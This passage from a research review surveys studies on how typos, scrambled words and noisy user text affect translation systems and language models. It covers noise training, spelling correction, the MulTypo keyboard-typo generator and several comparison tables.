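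Profiles with quite different kinds of error did similar damage at the same error rate, and Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. This finding concerns the harm errors do to a model trained on clean text. Two types of error that do equal harm may still need different training to repair, so fitting the training noise to human errors may still be useful. All their profiles also share the same eight kinds of change, so none resembles purely random typos.

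Náplava and colleagues then trained models for grammatical analysis, name recognition and translation on a mixture of clean and noisy text. They compared this with using a separate program to correct the spelling and grammar of noisy text before giving it to models trained only on clean text. Both methods helped on all three tasks at the error rates of the original collections. Correcting the text first worked better for grammatical analysis and name recognition, where training data were scarce, while noise training worked better for translation, which had a much larger training set and model.

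Both methods made results on clean text worse. They began to improve results at error rates of up to about 5% of words, depending on the task, which is close to the rates in essays by native students. Noise training would therefore bring little benefit on carefully written text. In grammatical analysis, models did best when the error rate in training was close to the rate in the test, whereas Heigold and colleagues found that the density of substitutions in training hardly mattered for tagging.

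The most realistic test in this group of studies uses 2,223 Czech sentences that people submitted to the translation website reverso.net, with their original errors. Annotators corrected the Czech and translated it into English. These sentences exist in both a noisy and a corrected version, unlike the Reddit comments that Karpukhin and colleagues used, so it is possible to calculate how much of the translation quality lost to errors is recovered by training.

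| System | BLEU, original sentences | BLEU, corrected sentences | Share of loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean training | 43.3 | 50.9 | – |
| Noise training | 47.0 | 50.5 | 49% |
| Correction program, then clean-trained model | 44.1 | 50.4 | 11% |

Noise training recovered nearly half of the performance lost on authentic text and lowered the score on corrected text by 0.4 BLEU. Náplava and colleagues calculated their error rates from collections that did not include writing by the website's users, so the gain carried over to a new group of writers.

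It is unclear how much of this gain comes from spelling. The training noise also included missing accents, wrong capitals and punctuation errors, and Czech speakers often leave out accents online. In another of the paper's tests, removing all accents from Czech text lowered the translation score by about 10 BLEU, so a model that had learned only to handle missing accents might recover much of the loss on these sentences. Náplava and colleagues do not break down the result by type of error and did not train a model on random edits for comparison.

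### Random edits or knowledge of human errors

Karpukhin and colleagues claim that training on random edits alone makes a model more robust to real misspellings. Only some of these results test that claim, because several of the training programs used information about the errors people make.

| Study | Information about human errors in the training noise | Test on human errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
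| Tasawong and colleagues | None beyond the choice of edits and the keyboard layout | 60 real queries |
| Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2024 | None beyond the choice of edits and the keyboard layout | The same 60 queries |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Not specified | Retyped questions |
| Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022 | Dictionary of misspellings, also used in the test | Injected misspellings, mixed with random typos |
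| Sengupta and colleagues | Error probabilities from natural data | Injected misspellings |
| Náplava and colleagues | Error rates from corrected text | Authentic user sentences |

The retrieval studies on DL-Typo are the clearest evidence outside translation that training on random edits helps with natural misspellings. The queries and their errors are real, and the training used neither a list of misspellings nor error frequencies. The main weakness is the small number of queries. NoiseQA might be a second case, but Ravichander and colleagues had both a keyboard generator and a list of human misspellings, and they do not specify which produced the spelling noise for training. The gain on retyped questions was also too small to be strong evidence.

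The main results of Sengupta and colleagues and of Náplava and colleagues support the weaker claim that synthetic noise can work well on human errors when it follows human error patterns. This is consistent with Belinkov and Bisk's call for more realistic synthetic noise. The random word splits in Sengupta and colleagues' experiments are an exception, because they were made without any information about errors and still recovered two thirds of the loss on ATIS.

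Studies that used more information about human errors mostly report larger gains, but the information may not be the reason. The closest comparison is in Czech translation, where Náplava and colleagues recovered 49% of the loss with fitted errors and Karpukhin and colleagues recovered at most 21% with random edits. Both used transformers, but Náplava and colleagues had far more training data. The tests also differed. Náplava and colleagues' test sentences contained missing accents and other errors that their training noise imitated directly, while Karpukhin and colleagues tested on text with learners' errors injected into about a quarter of the words. Neither group tried the other's noise on its own test, so the two figures can't show how much the fitted error rates contributed.

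## Language models pretrained on web text

Both translation studies trained their models from scratch on transcripts of talks and controlled which misspellings they added. Most current language models are first pretrained to predict words in huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. That text contains people's typos, so a pretrained model has probably seen every common family of character edit before anyone adds noise on purpose.

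Pretraining on web text makes it hard to distinguish matched training from transfer. If a pretrained model handles keyboard errors well, it may have learned from keyboard errors on web pages, or it may have generalized from other kinds of error. Researchers who test these models usually don't know how many typos of each kind the pretraining data contained. Their results show how robust a model is, but not whether training on one kind of error protected it against another.

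Pretraining on web text doesn't guarantee robustness either. RoBERTa had it, and still lost much of its accuracy in Eger and Benz's tests.

### Translation without noise training

Peters and Martins, in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared four kinds of translation system. The OPUS models are small transformers with 74 to 235 million parameters, each trained from scratch on translated text in one language pair. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and was also trained on translated text, but in 202 languages. Tower has 7 billion parameters and builds on Llama 2, a pretrained language model. OpenAI has not published the size or training data of the fourth system, GPT-3.5. None of the three open systems used a technique designed to make it robust.

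Peters and Martins put typos into 10% to 100% of the words in a standard test set. They scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that rates a translation against the source sentence and a human reference. They then fitted a straight line to the results for each system and each kind of typo:

COMET points lost ≈ s × share of words with a typo

The slope s estimates how many points a system would lose if every word had a typo. The next table lists s for German to English, along with each system's score on clean text.

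| System | Clean score | Swap | Deletion | Duplicated letter | Keyboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS | 88.2 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 35.2 | 64.5 |
| NLLB | 89.3 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 4.0 | 20.2 |
| Tower | 89.6 | 28.5 | 19.3 | 4.1 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 9.2 |

On clean text, the four systems score within 1.4 points of each other. With a swap in every word, OPUS would lose 66 points and GPT-3.5 would lose 4. OPUS lost the most in all eight translation directions and for all four kinds of typo.

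The larger systems' robustness varies with the type of noise and the language. Tower's loss is 88% smaller than OPUS's for duplicated letters, but only 54% smaller for keyboard errors. This may be because a duplicated letter leaves all the original letters in order, or because web text is full of spellings like "sooo". A swap in every word would lower GPT-3.5's score by 20.9 points when translating from Korean to English, almost five times as much as from German.

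A further test with swaps in English text counts against model size and the number of languages as explanations for robustness. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was about as robust as the full model, while M2M, another multilingual model of almost the same size, did nearly as badly as OPUS. Pretraining as a language model can't be the whole explanation either, because NLLB learned from translated text and was still more robust than Tower to all four kinds of German typo. Translated text can contain typos too, so the difference between NLLB and M2M may lie in their data, but Peters and Martins leave the cause open.

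The tokenizer doesn't explain much of GPT-3.5's advantage in English. Keyboard errors raised average tokens per word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. The errors split GPT-3.5's words almost as much as OPUS's, but GPT-3.5 translated the noisy text far better.

### Tweets and Reddit comments

The larger systems also did better on social-media text. On Michel and Neubig's French Reddit comments, GPT-3.5 scored 4.7 COMET points above OPUS, but only 0.2 points above it on clean French. Some of the wider gap probably comes from exposure to Reddit's vocabulary, since fine-tuning OPUS on Reddit text raised its score by 1.6 points. However, these comments have no cleaned version for comparison.

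Peters and Martins therefore ran a second test on MultiLexNorm, a collection of social-media posts, mostly tweets, each paired with a version that annotators put into standard spelling by hand. The annotators changed 6.9% of the words in the English posts, 8.9% in the German and 7.7% in the Spanish. Peters and Martins translated both versions of each post. MultiLexNorm has no reference translations, so they used a program that estimates translation quality without references, and measured how much lower the translation of the original spelling scored.

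| Direction | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to German | 6.54 | 2.73 | 1.74 | 1.15 |
| German to English | 4.04 | 2.70 | 2.18 | 1.32 |
| English to Spanish | 4.51 | 2.16 | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| Spanish to English | 2.80 | 2.39 | 1.98 | 0.91 |

Results on synthetic typos correctly predicted which systems would lose the most and the least, but not the order of the other two. NLLB was more robust than Tower to every kind of synthetic German typo, yet it lost more on German posts. That comparison depends on the measure, since NLLB's wording changed slightly less than Tower's between the two versions of a German post.

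Synthetic typos also exaggerated the differences between models. Averaged over the four kinds of German typo, OPUS lost about ten times as many points as GPT-3.5, but on German posts it lost only three times as many. This comparison is rough, because the two tests use different scores and the posts contain informal spellings as well as typos. Still, it agrees with the results for question answering and search, where generated typos were more useful for ranking models than for predicting how much real errors would lower their scores.

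Other defenses, such as spelling correction, also help a robust model less. Peters and Martins ran English text through spelling correctors before translating it into French. When at least half the words had typos, the better of the two correctors raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points. It helped NLLB and Tower less, and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score. On the Reddit comments, correction lowered every system's score by at least a point, because there were too few misspellings for fixing them to offset the corrector's own mistakes.

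Noise training might likewise add little to a model as robust as GPT-3.5. Peters and Martins added typos only to the test text, so they did not test this. They still consider it an open question how useful synthetic noise is for natural errors.

### Keyboard typos in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* that typos were still a problem for 18 open language models, although GPT-3.5's results might suggest otherwise. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families and had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

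Zhao and colleagues wrote a program called MulTypo, which imitates typing on the standard keyboard of each language. It first picks a word, with a probability that grows with the word's length:

P(word) = √(length of the word) / sum of √(length) over all words in the text

A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. The program then picks a position in the word, never choosing the first letter and choosing later letters more often. Finally, it picks a substitution, deletion or swap (a 28.25% chance each) or an insertion (15.25%). A substitution uses a letter from the next key to the left or right, and swaps only affect letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. The program doesn't edit numbers or number words, so that a typo can't change the answer to a maths problem.

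Volunteers and paid participants judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences from MulTypo, and 4.8 out of 15 from a program that made the same four edits without regard to the keyboard. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

The damage depended heavily on the task. With typos in 10% of words, the Qwen models' accuracy barely changed on natural language inference but fell from over 50% to about 45% on multiple-choice questions about a text. On school maths problems, it fell from about 40% to 27% when 70% of words had typos. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. Part of the difference may be that inference has three possible answers, so guessing gives 33% accuracy and a weak model's score has less room to fall.

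The next table gives the relative loss from typos in 10% of words, averaged over tasks. A negative figure means that the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
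| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues interpret this as models being more robust in languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin alphabet. Gemma's results fit that interpretation fairly well, apart from Greek, but Qwen's fit it less well because Qwen lost more in English than in Russian or Arabic. The set of tasks also differs between languages, so small differences in the table mean little.

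Larger models were usually more robust. The average loss at the 10% rate shrank from 9.9% in the smallest version to 3.7% in the largest for Gemma, and from 9.5% to 4.3% for OLMo. For Qwen, it was 5.7% in both the smallest and the largest version and 8.2% in the middle one. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) also reports an advantage for larger models, testing each model only on questions it had answered correctly without typos. The larger models still lost accuracy as the number of typos grew.

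Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text but did not reduce the damage from typos. The tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% on maths problems when 40% of words had typos. Tuned models often lost at least as many points as the untuned versions. A model with a higher clean score has more points to lose, so this doesn't prove that tuning makes a model more fragile. Adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't shrink the gap in scores between clean and misspelled questions either.

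### Whether exposure to typos is the reason

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because similar ones appeared in their pretraining data. They tested one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on three kinds of noise: random typos that ignore the keyboard, MulTypo's typos, and changes that people had made to words on Wikipedia. The next table gives the model's scores with noise in 40% of words.

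| Noise | Inference | Reading | Knowledge | Maths | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random typos | 48.8 | 63.2 | 33.2 | 26.0 | 30.2 |
| Wikipedia edits | 50.2 | 63.6 | 33.9 | 36.2 | 28.1 |
| MulTypo | 49.3 | 64.9 | 37.5 | 42.7 | 31.4 |

The model did better on the Wikipedia edits than on random typos in only 8 of 15 comparisons, which covered five tasks at three noise rates. It scored highest on MulTypo's typos in 12 of the 15, although Zhao and colleagues describe MulTypo's effect as generally between the other two. If exposure were the main reason, the Wikipedia edits should have been the easiest, since people made them.

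The comparison isn't a fair test of exposure. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with another that has a different meaning, which no amount of exposure to typos would undo. MulTypo also has advantages because it leaves first letters and number words unchanged. Leaving number words unchanged could explain much of its lead in maths, if the other two methods altered them.

A controlled experiment would change only the pretraining text. Sengupta and colleagues came closest by pretraining BERT further on misspelled text, which helped far less than including misspellings in the final training. Typos in pretraining may therefore help a model little once it has been trained on a task with clean text. But the extra pretraining was short compared with full pretraining on web text, and BERT is a small model by current standards.

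### Scrambled words

People rarely scramble all the inner letters of a word by accident, so a model that can read scrambled words is less likely to have learned this from examples in its pretraining text. It's still possible, because a popular text with scrambled letters has spread across the web.

Chenxi Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, looked inside three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They took words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "relationship", and scrambled part of the inside, which gave "relatinioshp". At each layer of the network, they compared the vector for the intact word with the vector for the last token of the scrambled one. Their measure is cosine similarity:

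similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors, and a similarity of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The vectors were unrelated at the input. In the two smaller models they grew more alike from layer to layer, so the network reassembled the word from its fragments. The final similarity was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. In the largest model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers, perhaps because the model began to represent them as different words.

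Hiding the rest of the sentence made little difference. Chenxi Wang and colleagues conclude that the models recover scrambled words mainly from the letters, whereas people also use context when the letters are not enough. The study's use of long words may have contributed to this result. Hardly any other word has the same letters as "relationship", so a model doesn't need context to identify it.

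Short words such as "form" and "from" can become indistinguishable when their letters are scrambled. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how common this is in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English text. If only the first and last letters stay in place, 1,372 of the corpus's 1.1 million distinct words (about 0.12%) become indistinguishable from another word. If all the letters can move, the share is about 1.3%.

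In the remaining cases, context is usually enough to identify the word. Sperduti and Moreo removed these words from their sentences and had BERT choose among the candidates. It chose correctly about 97% of the time, though it did badly on a few pairs, such as "spectre" and "sceptre". The rest of each sentence was spelled normally, which made the task easier than reading a text in which every word is scrambled.

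Sperduti and Moreo also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia. They trained one on normal text, one on text with the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order ("noise" became "niose"), and one on text with all the letters of each word in alphabetical order ("einos"). Sorting turns every scramble of a word into the same string, which makes a model immune to scrambles in the same way as Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar.

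After equal training, the model for normal text averaged 0.712 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 0.675 for the model with sorted inner letters and 0.694 for the one with fully sorted words. With four times as much training, the model with sorted inner letters reached 0.709, while the one with fully sorted words stayed at 0.694. The model for normal text did not get the extra training, so sorting may lower scores by more than these results suggest.

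Scrambling therefore destroys little of the information in English text. If the same is true of German and French, Belinkov and Bisk's clean-trained models collapsed on scrambled words mostly because they failed to use letters that were still there. This also suggests that meanChar scored poorly on clean text more because it averages the letters than because it confuses words with the same letters. Sperduti and Moreo did not test their models on deletions, insertions or substitutions, so their experiments don't show whether training on scrambles helps with other edits.

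### Fine-tuning on typos

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fine-tuned a large language model on one family of typos and then tested it on other families or on human misspellings.

*Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) comes closest. It reports on fine-tuning Google's Gemini Nano to correct errors, using about 1.2 million synthetic examples produced with help from another language model. The tuned model was competitive on a separate set of errors from public web text, even though the synthetic errors may have been different. Tuning on the small set of web errors instead was less reliable, because performance could fall quickly after too many training steps. This supports synthetic training data in general, but the model's task was to correct text, as in Kuznetsov and Urdiales's experiments, not to do another task despite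 the errors.

Strict leave-one-out training is impossible with a model pretrained on web text, because that text already contains the family of noise that the researchers would leave out. Researchers could still measure what noise training adds by fine-tuning one copy of the model on clean text and another on text with, say, swapped characters, then comparing the two on deletions and on real misspellings. Both copies would have seen the same typos in pretraining, so a consistent advantage for the second copy would have to come from the swaps.
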